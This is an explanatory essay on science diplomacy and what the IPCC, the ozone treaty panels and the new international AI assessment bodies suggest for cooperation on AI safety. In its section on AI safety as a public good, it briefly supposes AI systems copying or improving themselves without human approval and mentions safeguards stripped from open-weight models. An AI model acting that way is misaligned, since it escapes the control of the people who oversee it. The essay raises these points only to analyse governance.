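# Science diplomacy and international AI cooperation: what climate, health and physics institutions can and cannot teach

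## What science diplomacy means and which problems it addresses

Science diplomacy is the use of scientific advice, joint research or contact between scientists to support relations and agreements between states. The term covers institutions that do quite different work. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate research for governments. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, lets its member states share accelerators that few of them could afford alone. The World Health Organization led the campaign that eradicated smallpox. People who want governments to cooperate on artificial intelligence (AI) often propose copying one of these institutions. Whether that would work depends on what governments wanted from the original and on the kind of problem they faced.

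### Purposes

*New frontiers in science diplomacy* (2010) introduced the vocabulary usually used to divide the field, which is based on three purposes. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published it after a joint meeting with the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). The practice itself is older. In 1723, the Royal Society appointed a Foreign Secretary to correspond with scientists abroad, nearly sixty years before the British government had a minister of that name.

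"Science in diplomacy" means giving scientific advice to the people who make foreign policy. The IPCC is the best-known case, and in 2008 Norway's foreign minister suggested a similar panel on nuclear disarmament. "Diplomacy for science" means that governments negotiate so that researchers can work together. They may sign agreements for a machine that no single country could afford, such as CERN's Large Hadron Collider, or sort out visas and intellectual property. "Science for diplomacy" means using joint research to improve relations between states, and the research itself may matter little. After Libya gave up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, the first bilateral treaty it agreed with the United States, in 2004, was a scientific one.

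The categories of science diplomacy overlap. In 2010 the Royal Society put CERN's collider under diplomacy for science, but put CERN's founding, as a bridge between nations after the Second World War, under science for diplomacy. Participants in a 2023 roundtable still found the three headings useful but thought some clarification would help, according to the Royal Society's summary, *Science diplomacy*. The Royal Society's *Science diplomacy in an era of disruption* (2025) cut the three headings to two, on the grounds that people confused the similar wording and that many activities fitted more than one category.

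Under the new scheme, "science impacting diplomacy" covers expert advice and research that improves relations. "Diplomacy impacting science" covers agreements on large facilities, but also sanctions, limits on visiting scholars and rules on research security, meaning the protection of sensitive work from theft or hostile use. Including these obstacles is the more important change. In 2010 the two bodies wrote that scientific values "are the same the world over". By 2025 they accepted the criticism that they had been too optimistic and described science diplomacy as a tool that governments and large companies use for their own ends, including rivalry. One of their examples was the science and technology agreement between the United States and China, which the two governments had recently renewed, excluding AI and semiconductors.

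Robinson, Adamson and colleagues (2025) argued in *Can science diplomacy keep up with a world in crisis?* that the revised framework oversimplifies power, politics and expertise. Its categories also still overlap. The Royal Society and the AAAS moved science for diplomacy under "science impacting diplomacy", but their other heading, "diplomacy impacting science", includes research agreements whose real aim is better relations. The 2010 scheme is still more useful for comparing institutions because it sorts them by what a government hopes to get from the science, although the 2025 scheme better accounts for governments also blocking research when it suits them.

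### Do experts change what states want?

Much of the case for science diplomacy rests on a theory about how specialists influence governments. The political scientist Peter Haas gave the theory its best-known form in 1992. He used the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about a problem's causes, agree on how to test claims about it, hold some values in common and favour roughly the same policies.

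Haas thought these groups matter most when officials are uncertain. A minister facing a new technical problem may not know what the country's interest is, let alone how to pursue it, and so turns to people who can explain which actions lead to which harms. Once some of those people hold posts in ministries and international secretariats, the government adopts their account of the problem. Haas had developed this idea by studying the clean-up of the Mediterranean, where states with little else in common accepted pollution controls that marine scientists and ecologists had promoted. By his account, the governments that had brought such experts into their ranks did the most to control pollution.

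Sceptics reply that Haas has the order wrong, because states already have interests and take up science when it serves them. Even Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024), which argues for scientist-led talks on AI, warns that policymakers can "co-opt, re-frame or even blame" supposedly independent expertise. The Royal Society and the AAAS observed in 2025 that politicians sometimes put off hard decisions by falsely claiming that the science is uncertain. The renewed agreement between Washington and Beijing also fits the sceptics' account, since the two governments kept cooperating except in the fields where they compete hardest.

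Both accounts can be true at different stages of a problem. Experts have the most influence before a government has worked out what it stands to gain or lose, and much less afterwards. AI has features of both stages. Officials are unsure how dangerous advanced systems will become, which is the condition Haas described, but many are already convinced that their country needs the strongest AI it can get. It is also unclear whether AI safety specialists form an epistemic community across borders. In 2024, Chatham House found no global consensus on what AI safety means or how to measure it, and noted that China defined the risks more explicitly in terms of sovereignty, social stability and national security than Western governments did.

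### Kinds of public good

Governments that agree on the evidence may still fail to act on it. How hard it is to act depends on the structure of the problem, and the most useful guide here is *Why Cooperate?*, in which the economist Scott Barrett (2007) studied why states do or do not supply global public goods. Whiteside (2009), in a review of the book, explained that a person can use a public good without leaving less for others, and that it is typically impossible to shut anyone out. The classic example is a lighthouse. Every ship benefits no matter who pays for the lamp, so each shipowner is tempted to let somebody else pay.

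Barrett classified global public goods by whose contribution matters. To see how three of his types differ, suppose three states put efforts of 10, 6 and 1 into a common purpose.

- With a **single best effort**, everyone gets the largest contribution, max(10, 6, 1) = 10.
- With a **weakest link**, everyone gets only the smallest, min(10, 6, 1) = 1.
- With an **aggregate effort**, everyone gets the total, 10 + 6 + 1 = 17.

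If the strongest state doubles its effort to 20, the best-effort good doubles to 20 and the aggregate good rises to 27, while the weakest-link good stays at 1. If the weakest state instead raises its effort from 1 to 2, the weakest-link good doubles and the best-effort good does not change.

The discovery of a new particle is a single best effort. Once one laboratory publishes the discovery, physicists everywhere have the result, and a second discovery adds little beyond confirmation. Deflecting an asteroid works the same way. A state has reason to supply such a good alone if it would gain more than the cost, although another review of *Why Cooperate?* pointed out that its leaders would still prefer that another capable country pay. If the cost exceeds what any one state would gain, as with a large collider, several states have to share it.

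Eradicating smallpox required every country to stop its spread, including those with the least equipped health services. As long as the virus circulated in one country, travellers could carry it back to countries that had already eliminated it. Rich states therefore had a selfish reason to pay for vaccination in poor ones.

Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is an aggregate effort, meaning that the result depends on the total cut by all states together. Monaco and Montenegro could stay out of a climate agreement without doing it much harm. But because success does not require every state to take part, any state can hope that the others will make the cuts.

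Barrett's fourth type, mutual restraint, concerns what states ought not to do, such as test nuclear weapons. A test ban requires no laboratory and little money, but each party must forgo something it could do and might benefit from. Barrett treated common standards, such as international time, separately. These are comparatively easy to achieve, because a country that keeps its own time mostly inconveniences itself.

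### Where AI safety falls

AI safety spans more than one of these types because it involves at least three tasks with different structures. An institution that suits one task may not help with the others.

Finding a safety method is a best-effort task. If one laboratory worked out how to stop an AI system from copying or improving itself without human approval, every other developer could in principle use the result. Rivals have shared safety technology before. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The United States benefited from Soviet weapons being harder to set off by mistake, and the early devices were simple enough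 to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the bombs. Rivals could share an AI safety method in the same way if the country sharing it also benefited from the other's use of it and could explain it without revealing anything sensitive. The second condition is harder to meet, because developers may not be able to describe how they made a model safe without revealing how they built it.

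Getting everyone to use the method is closer to a weakest-link task, because careful developers cannot protect the world from a careless one whose system is just as capable. The comparison with smallpox is not exact, because a country with no advanced AI industry cannot be the weak link in developing AI. But the number of possible weak links grows when developers release model weights, the trained parameters that allow anyone with suitable hardware to run and alter a model. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by forty experts from every region, records that later users can strip the safeguards from such models and that the developers can neither monitor how the models are used nor intervene. A method that is easy to remove may therefore fail to protect anyone, even if it is available to everyone.

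Slowing a race requires mutual restraint. Suppose two states can each pause or continue a dangerous line of development, and each outcome is scored by its value to each state. If both pause, each gets 3, and if both continue, each gets 1. If only one pauses, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each state does better by continuing, whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both continue and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and goodwill between scientists does not remove it.

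Evidence might change what governments think a lead is worth. Suppose both governments come to believe that a system its makers cannot control would harm the winner along with everyone else, so that the value of pressing on alone falls from 4 to 2. Pausing is then the best reply to a rival that pauses. Haas's experts could matter a good deal in bringing about this change, and the United Nations panel's finding that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking is the sort of claim that could persuade governments. But each side would still press on if it expected the other to do so, so each needs to know what the other is doing. That requires verification, meaning technical methods by which one party can check another's claims, which shared assessments cannot provide.

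### Working together or in parallel

These tasks also differ in how closely states must work together. Bucknall and colleagues use "coordination" for cases where parties acknowledge shared views, or agree on common goals and then pursue them separately. Their example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union reaffirmed a shared intent to guide AI towards beneficial uses, with no joint work to follow. They use "collaboration" when parties pursue a shared goal jointly, as the AI safety institutes of the United States and Britain, government bodies that test advanced models, did in a joint testing exercise. "Cooperation" covers both. They acknowledge that scholars use these terms differently, and Barrett uses "coordination" to mean agreement on common standards.

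The distinction matters because collaboration exposes each side's people, methods and sometimes equipment to the other, and coordination largely does not. A shared laboratory requires collaboration. Restraint needs only coordination, provided that the parties have some way to check on each other. Adopting safety methods also needs only coordination, since each government can impose them on its own developers. Rivals may therefore be able to get a fair part of what they need through coordination alone. But coordination can have almost no substance, as when ministers reaffirm a shared intent without changing anything that developers do.

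### Who has the computing power

The number of governments that must take part depends on who can build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), and very few can. According to the United Nations panel, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%. American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

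The gap between the United States and China looks smaller in models than in computing power. The panel reports 59 "notable" models in 2025 from institutions in the United States, 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else. That gives China about a third of the total, roughly twice its share of computing power. The computing figures cover only publicly known clusters and sort them by physical location, and a notable model is not necessarily a frontier one. The United States still ranks first and China second on both measures, with everyone else well behind.

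This concentration helps mutual restraint in principle, because an agreement between two governments would cover most of the frontier, whereas a climate agreement needs dozens of large emitters. But it also makes restraint very hard, because those two governments are each other's main rivals. Spreading safety methods requires more than two governments, because models with open weights can end up anywhere. The panel noted that most governments, including many in advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable models.

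Private firms produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, and they make many of the decisions about safeguards, testing and release. A state that promises restraint in AI therefore has to make companies keep that promise, whereas the states that founded CERN could commit their own money and their own laboratory.

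## How the IPCC produces findings that governments accept

Shared evidence can change what governments think a race is worth, but only if they accept it. The IPCC has the most elaborate procedure for winning that acceptance. Two United Nations bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, founded the IPCC in 1988. Climate scientists had already written assessments for various agencies, but *Inside the IPCC* recounts that there was no established forum where governments had to consider the research together.

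The IPCC carries out scientific assessments, in which appointed experts review existing research for governments. It does no experiments of its own. Its 195 member governments take part in both the start and the end of the process. Each cycle produces three main reports, on physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on mitigation (cutting emissions), followed by a synthesis of all three. The reports must be relevant to policy but neutral about it. Authors may state how fast emissions would have to fall to hold warming to 1.5°C, but they may not tell governments to make the cuts.

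### One report from start to finish

The physical science report of the sixth assessment, finished in August 2021, took a little over four years. According to the IPCC's chronology, work began in May 2017 with a meeting in Addis Ababa to draft the outline, and governments approved the outline that September. The outline determines which subjects get a chapter, so it gives governments their first chance to shape the report. *Politics of Approval*, a scholarly study of the panel, documents attempts at this stage to limit how the authors write about climate change.

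The IPCC then gave governments, observer organisations and its own bureau members six weeks to nominate authors. In January 2018 the bureaus, the groups of scientists whom governments elect to run the assessment, chose 234 volunteers from 64 countries. Thirty-one coordinating lead authors and 167 lead authors wrote the report, and 36 review editors checked that they dealt properly with reviewers' comments. About 41% of the 234 came from developing countries or economies in transition, and 63% were new to the IPCC.

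They assessed some 14,000 publications and wrote successive drafts. Experts reviewed the first draft in 2019 and sent 23,462 comments. Experts and governments reviewed the second in 2020 and sent 51,387. In 2021 governments sent another 3,158 on the final draft of the summary. The IPCC counted 1,891 individual reviewers and 47 governments. According to the IPCC's factsheet on review (IPCC, 2024), authors must answer every comment on the first two drafts in writing, and the panel later publishes the drafts, comments and replies. Critics can therefore find out why their objections were rejected. The comments on those two drafts required about 380 replies for each of the 198 coordinating and lead authors.

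The last step is endorsement by governments, for which a second IPCC factsheet (2024) distinguishes three levels. Government delegates *approve* the summary for policymakers by discussing and agreeing every line with the authors present. They *accept* the full report as comprehensive, objective and balanced without going through its text. The intermediate level, *adoption*, is used for the synthesis report and goes section by section. In 2021, delegates therefore argued over the wording of about 30 pages and accepted about 2,500. They met online from 26 July to 6 August, in what the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 26 July* (2021) described as an unprecedented virtual session.

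Delegates decide by consensus, so a few governments can hold up a sentence that all the others support. The authors attend to make sure that each change agrees with the chapters, and Live Science's *How are IPCC reports written* notes that they can veto text they consider inaccurate. This veto should stop governments from adding false statements to the summary, though they can still block true ones.

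Changes to the summary can also lead to changes in the longer report, but the rules allow only those needed to keep the two consistent. A list of such changes accompanied the IPCC's *Climate Change 2021* (2021). One edit replaced "about 10 years earlier than the midpoint" with "in the early part". Another added a sentence stating that the ocean kept warming and hot extremes over land kept increasing during a period covered by a comparison of observed and modelled trends.

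The procedure is slow even when nobody obstructs it. The pandemic added about six weeks to the second review, but planned stages took up most of the four years. Authors could cite only research that journals had accepted before a cut-off date, which the IPCC sets one to three months before the final draft. Governments then needed time to read and comment, so the newest research in the report was some months old when they approved it.

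### What "likely" means

Scientists and diplomats can agree on a sentence and still understand it differently, because "likely" might mean slightly better than even to one reader and nearly certain to another. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) therefore tied such words to probabilities, and the sixth assessment kept the scale.

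| Term | Probability | Opposite term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | at least 66% | Unlikely | at most 33% |
| Very likely | at least 90% | Very unlikely | at most 10% |
| Virtually certain | at least 99% | Exceptionally unlikely | at most 1% |

Between "unlikely" and "likely", from 33% to 66%, authors write "about as likely as not".

Confidence has a separate scale of five levels, from "very low" to "very high". The level depends on the amount and quality of the evidence for a finding, and on how far that evidence and the experts agree. It is not a probability. If a single untested model put the chance of some event at 95%, for example, authors would have little confidence in that number, and the guidance would discourage them from calling the event "very likely". If the evidence is thin and experts disagree, authors should say so without assigning a confidence level. If the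 evidence is overwhelming, they can state the finding as fact, as they did in 2021 when they called it "unequivocal" that human influence had warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land.

The 2021 summary's estimate of human-caused warming is an example of this system. The IPCC gave a likely range of 0.8°C to 1.3°C between 1850–1900 and 2010–2019, with a best estimate of 1.07°C. "Likely" means that the authors saw at least a two-in-three chance that the true figure lay within the range. They did not state a confidence level for the estimate. Under the guidance, authors may omit it when they give a probability and their confidence is high or very high, so a reader who knows the rules can infer that the evidence was strong.

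The same paragraph divides the warming by cause. Greenhouse gases likely contributed between 1.0°C and 2.0°C. Other human influences, mainly aerosols (tiny airborne particles that reflect sunlight), likely offset between 0.0°C and 0.8°C of it. The sun and volcanoes changed the temperature by no more than about 0.1°C either way, and natural variability within the climate system by no more than about 0.2°C. The midpoints of the two human ranges give 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1°C, close to the best estimate. The ranges for the parts are wider than the range for the total because thermometers measure total warming directly, whereas scientists have to estimate how much warming the aerosols have masked.

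Fixed terms also help authors in the approval session. A delegate who asks to replace "very likely" with "likely" is asking them to lower the minimum probability from 90% to 66%, and they can respond with the evidence in the chapter. But Mastrandrea and colleagues warned that readers may interpret the same word differently when the consequences seem larger.

### What approval buys

De Pryck writes in *Governmental Approval* that approval makes governments active participants in the assessment and gives them ownership of the text. A minister will find it harder to dismiss a report whose every sentence their own delegation agreed to than one written by foreign academics. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) considered the IPCC as a model for AI in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*. They credit government support with helping findings pass directly into national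 and international policy. They also think the negotiation itself is valuable, because the officials involved later meet in other forums.

Commentators credit the IPCC's fifth assessment with informing the temperature goal of the 2015 Paris Agreement. Under the agreement, governments review their collective progress every five years in a "global stocktake". Bill Hare, head of the research institute Climate Analytics, said in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the IPCC timetable that the panel's authors attended workshops during the first stocktake and pushed back when countries made arguments that the reports contradicted.

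Approval does not oblige a government to act on a finding or even to welcome it later. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report and offered only to "note" it. However, they objected only to the wording and did not try to reopen the findings.

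### What approval costs

The best-known dispute over an IPCC summary took place in Berlin in April 2014, when governments met to approve the mitigation summary of the fifth assessment. Figures in the draft grouped countries by income and showed how much each group's emissions had grown. Much of the growth since 2000 had come from upper-middle-income countries, which included China. Several developing countries objected. The UN climate convention of 1992 had placed the heavier duties on a fixed list of developed countries, and countries were negotiating the agreement that would replace this division. Grouping countries by income might have suggested a new way to divide those duties. Governments cut the figures and the text on emissions by income group from the summary.

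Delegates also cut almost 75% of the section on international cooperation, including nearly all the explanations and examples, according to the economist Robert Stavins, who had helped lead the chapter it was based on. In an open letter, *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014), he wrote that they would agree only to text that made no government uncomfortable. Many of the delegates were also climate negotiators, which Stavins thought gave them a conflict of interest.

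Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha, who had also worked on the report, did not see the Berlin meeting as politics defeating science. In *Political implications of data presentation* (2014), they argued that any grouping of countries carries political implications. The emissions figures were sound, but the data did not require sorting countries by income. The report could have shown emissions per person or cumulative emissions since industrialisation, and different governments would have complained. This defence of the meeting is stronger for the figures than for the section on cooperation, where governments removed findings about how agreements perform.

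The deleted figures stayed in the technical summary and the full report, which governments accepted without editing. They became less prominent, which matters because few officials read beyond the summary for policymakers. Deletion on this scale is not typical. Mach, Freeman and colleagues compared successive drafts in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (2016) and found that government review and approval generally made the text longer.

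Some critics make the broader charge that IPCC findings are too cautious. Pouget and colleagues mention the accusation that political compromise has made the IPCC's predictions too optimistic. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction* (2013), also found a tendency to underestimate, but they attributed much of it to scientists themselves, who prize restraint and fear being called alarmist, and so tend to "err on the side of least drama".

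Sea level is the strongest case. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. It stated that this range left out any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow, because it did not think the research allowed an estimate. The 2013 report included some of this effect and projected 26 to 82 centimetres by the end of the century, over a slightly different period. The lower range was in the 2007 chapters as well as the summary, so line-by-line approval of the summary cannot have been the main cause of the lower figures.

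*Comparing climate projections to observations up to 2011* (Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave, 2012) found that sea level had risen by 3.2 millimetres a year since 1993, 60% faster than the IPCC's best estimate of 2.0. Temperature had risen about as fast as projected. The panel has also overestimated change, as when its 2007 report on impacts wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. That error helped prompt an outside review of the panel's procedures.

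The evidence therefore suggests that the IPCC has been cautious about particular processes, especially those scientists understand too poorly to model, rather than uniformly biased. Mastrandrea and colleagues addressed part of the problem in their guidance. They warned that groups of experts tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggested that each author write down an estimate before discussion begins. They also urged authors to report unlikely outcomes with severe effects, which a central range leaves out.

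### The dispute over the seventh assessment

Governments also decide when the reports appear. In each of the first six cycles they agreed on a timetable within two years, and in the first within seven months. The seventh cycle began in July 2023, but by October 2026 governments had failed to agree on a timetable at six consecutive meetings. IISD's *IPCC-63 Reveals Entrenched Positions on AR7 Workplan* reported that many delegates thought governments were micromanaging the panel's elected scientists.

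Governments disagree over whether the IPCC should finish all three reports before the second global stocktake ends at the COP33 climate summit in November 2028. The European Union, small island states and many other countries want it to. India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kenya have pressed for the reports on impacts and mitigation to come later. They argue that authors and officials in poorer countries need more time to prepare and review drafts, and that an earlier cut-off date would exclude work that researchers there are still trying to publish. They also argue that the IPCC has a wider purpose than supplying the stocktake.

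Opponents suspect that some of these governments simply want to keep the reports out of the negotiations. The French government complained of attempts to "arbitrarily slow down" publication. De Pryck told Carbon Brief that there was clearly obstruction but some concerns about inclusion were legitimate. The consensus rule gives a government the same power to delay whatever its motive.

The meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 narrowed the choice to four timetables. Bomzan (2026) lists the dates in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that favours the slower pace. All four timetables would deliver the physical science report in April or May 2028. Two would deliver the reports on impacts and mitigation by September or October 2028, one would delay the mitigation report until February 2029, and the slowest would delay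 both until 2029. The technical phase of the stocktake closes in June 2028, so even the fastest timetable would deliver those two reports only in time for the final political talks.

The mismatch predates this dispute. Stocktakes come every five years, while IPCC cycles have lately taken about seven. According to Bomzan, the panel considered in 2017 whether to shorten its cycle, lengthen it with interim updates, or write special reports for each stocktake, but the group it set up to decide could not agree.

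Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, had warned that publication in time for the stocktake would be possible only with a decision before the end of 2026. He suspended the Addis Ababa session without a decision or a budget, which left the panel in a "serious funding crisis", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Positions had changed little by the COP31 summit in November, where China backed Kenya's request for more time and resources, according to Europa Press' *El IPCC sigue sin acordar el calendario de trabajo*.

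When the session resumed online in early December, governments agreed a budget for 2027 but postponed the decision on the timetable until a March meeting in Singapore. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported the panel's statement that work on all the planned reports could continue. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called the statement "optimistic", even "misleading", because the work would go on under very difficult conditions. Drafting has continued throughout, but the panel, which has also had to deal with the withdrawal of the United States, now has no agreed date for any of its three main reports.

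### How the ozone panels feed a treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 connects scientific advice to legal obligations much more closely. It controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. The treaty requires its parties to reconsider the controls at least every four years, using current scientific, environmental, technical and economic information, and to convene expert panels beforehand. Three panels now assess, respectively, the state of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss on health and the environment, and the available alternatives and their costs.

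The experts on these panels decide their own conclusions, without line-by-line approval from governments. The technology panel includes people from companies that make or use the chemicals. They are well placed to judge whether a substitute works, but they may also favour their employers.

Parties can then quickly tighten the limits on a chemical that the treaty already covers by adopting an "adjustment". They must first seek consensus, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority is enough, as long as it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries. The adjustment binds every party six months after formal notice, without new ratification. Parties need an amendment only to add a new chemical, and it binds only the countries that ratify it.

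The parties soon used these powers. The original treaty required industrialised countries to halve their CFC consumption by the end of the century. In 1989 the first panels reported that this cut would not protect the ozone layer and that industry could give up nearly all CFCs by 2000. In 1990 the parties agreed to end consumption in industrialised countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Developing countries got more time and a fund, paid for by richer parties, to cover their extra costs. No IPCC finding can tighten a country's obligations in this way, because under the Paris Agreement each government sets its own target.

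Atmospheric scientists also help check compliance. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Montzka and colleagues used air measurements to show that emissions of this banned chemical had risen since 2012, although countries reported almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions later fell.

### Why the ozone treaty worked

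The treaty has succeeded by most measures. Countries had phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances, according to the scientific panel's 2022 assessment. Ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica, according to the same assessment.

In *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), Peter Haas used his theory of epistemic communities to explain much of this. He argued that a network of atmospheric scientists and like-minded officials had led the United States to favour strict controls and had helped persuade other governments. The behaviour of DuPont, the largest CFC producer, supports his argument. In early March 1988, the company's chairman told American senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, an international panel of scientists reported that ozone was already declining and that CFCs were largely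 responsible for the losses over Antarctica. Within days, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

The chronology is also awkward for Haas. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, but researchers had not yet settled its cause when governments signed the treaty in September 1987. Negotiators accepted a 50% cut based on theory and models. This suggests that governments will act on uncertain science if action is cheap enough.

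Barrett emphasizes costs and incentives. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) he cites US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths. Even if no other country had cut CFCs, the United States would have gained $1,373 billion for the same cost, so it had reason to act whatever others did. A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest expected to sell the substitutes. Frontier AI also has few producers, but they have no obvious substitute to sell if they give up a dangerous line of development.

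The treaty also made it costly to stay out. Parties had to ban imports of CFCs from countries that had not joined, and later exports to them. As more countries joined, those outside lost both suppliers and customers. Protecting the ozone layer, like limiting climate change, depends on countries' combined efforts, so each country is tempted to leave the work to others. Trade measures and payments to poorer countries did much to remove that temptation.

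These explanations are more compatible than they seem. The American government could weigh $3,575 billion in benefits against the cost only because of research on how CFCs affect ozone and how ultraviolet light affects health. The technology panel then showed that going further would cost less than many companies had claimed. Science could show governments that acting was worth the cost, but it could not have made acting worthwhile if the costs had exceeded the benefits.

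Cutting greenhouse gas emissions was a much worse bargain for most governments than protecting the ozone layer. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) compares the ozone figures with an estimate for the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, under which the United States would have paid $325 billion for $12 billion in benefits. Such estimates depend heavily on how economists value future damage, and later research has tended to put that damage higher. But the whole economy depended on fossil fuels in a way it never depended on CFCs, and cheap substitutes did not exist in 1997. Kyoto also had no trade measures against countries that stayed out.

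Authoritative science has not been enough to cut emissions. By the IPCC's own figures, the world emitted 54% more greenhouse gases in 2019 than in 1990, the year of its first report, even though its findings had grown firmer. Emissions growth slowed from 2.1% a year in the 2000s to 1.3% in the 2010s, and without the IPCC governments might have done less to support the clean technologies that have since become cheap, but nobody can measure how much the panel contributed to the slowdown. The ozone panels achieved more with less government approval of their text, because the parties they advised could afford to follow the advice and had a treaty that let them act on it quickly.

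## Scientific panels that assess AI

Two bodies now publish regular scientific assessments of AI for governments. Britain launched the International AI Safety Report in 2023, and the United Nations created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Governments do not approve the text of either assessment, so both bodies can publish every year, but they cannot claim that governments have agreed to their findings. It is therefore misleading to call the UN panel an "IPCC for AI", a label that Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) notes both critics and supporters have used.

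### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. With support from 28 countries and the European Union, Britain commissioned a report reviewing the scientific evidence on risks from advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chaired the report. Pouget and colleagues write that Britain set the procedure on its own and gave him full editorial control.

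The writers came from many countries and several fields. Like the IPCC, they reviewed existing research and did no experiments. They covered what general-purpose AI systems can do, how well anyone can test them and make them safer, and risks such as malicious use. Thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations each had a representative on an advisory panel, whose members commented on drafts and could record their disagreement. In the interim edition of May 2024, the Irish representative objected that the tone was "excessively negative". The objection was published as a short dissent, whereas under the IPCC's rules a government could have held up the summary over it.

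The first full edition, by 96 experts, came out in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. Bengio and his colleagues then concluded that the field was moving too fast for a yearly report alone, so they published two shorter updates, one in October 2025 on new capabilities and their implications for risk, and one in November on technical safeguards and risk management. The second full edition, by more than 100 experts, followed in February 2026.

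Governments back the report by nominating someone to its advisory panel, which does not commit them to the findings. The United States and China both backed the first edition. China, Britain and the European Union backed the second, but Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to. The refusal could not block publication, because the chair does not need any government's consent. However, the government with the most influence over frontier developers had distanced itself from the assessment.

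Pouget and colleagues admired the interim edition but listed several limits. It covered only general-purpose AI and left out systems already in wide use, such as facial recognition. It covered risks but not benefits, which many governments care about at least as much. Most of the participating countries were rich.

### How the United Nations set up its panel

The UN panel began as a recommendation from an AI advisory body appointed by the Secretary-General. According to Minkara (2026), that body spent nearly a year studying gaps in international discussions of AI and concluded that the discussions needed a factual basis. In September 2024, member states agreed to create a panel, and then took eleven months to settle its terms.

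The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), also known as resolution 79/325, sets out how the UN's scientific panel on AI works. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they must produce one summary report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and they may add shorter "thematic briefs" when they see a need. They synthesise existing research and, like the IPCC, may inform policy but not prescribe it. The resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting where the panel presents its report to governments, companies and other groups.

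The Secretary-General proposes the members after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and 34 other countries have one. Americans and Chinese hold four of the 40 seats, although companies from their countries develop almost all the leading models. But nationality is an imperfect guide to influence. Four members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026).

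The resolution confines the panel to non-military AI. A draft that the UN General Assembly considered in June 2025 stated only that the resolution "focuses on" the non-military domain, but the final text extends the limit to the activities of the panel and the dialogue. In its first report, the panel interpreted this as excluding the military aspects of autonomous weapons and of chemical and biological misuse. The panel can therefore tell governments whether AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) obey instructions, but not what happens when armies use them. This gap is serious for rivals such as the United States and China, whose fear of falling behind is partly military.

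### The vote on its members

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution in August 2025 without a vote, but the United States requested a vote on the appointment of the panel's members on 12 February 2026. Its representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). She added that the UN should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition.

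The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour along with Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, citing his links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

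Governments that supported the panel also wanted different things from it. China asked it to make a "core issue" of capacity-building, which means helping countries with less expertise and equipment. Britain was more concerned with procedure and urged the members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreement.

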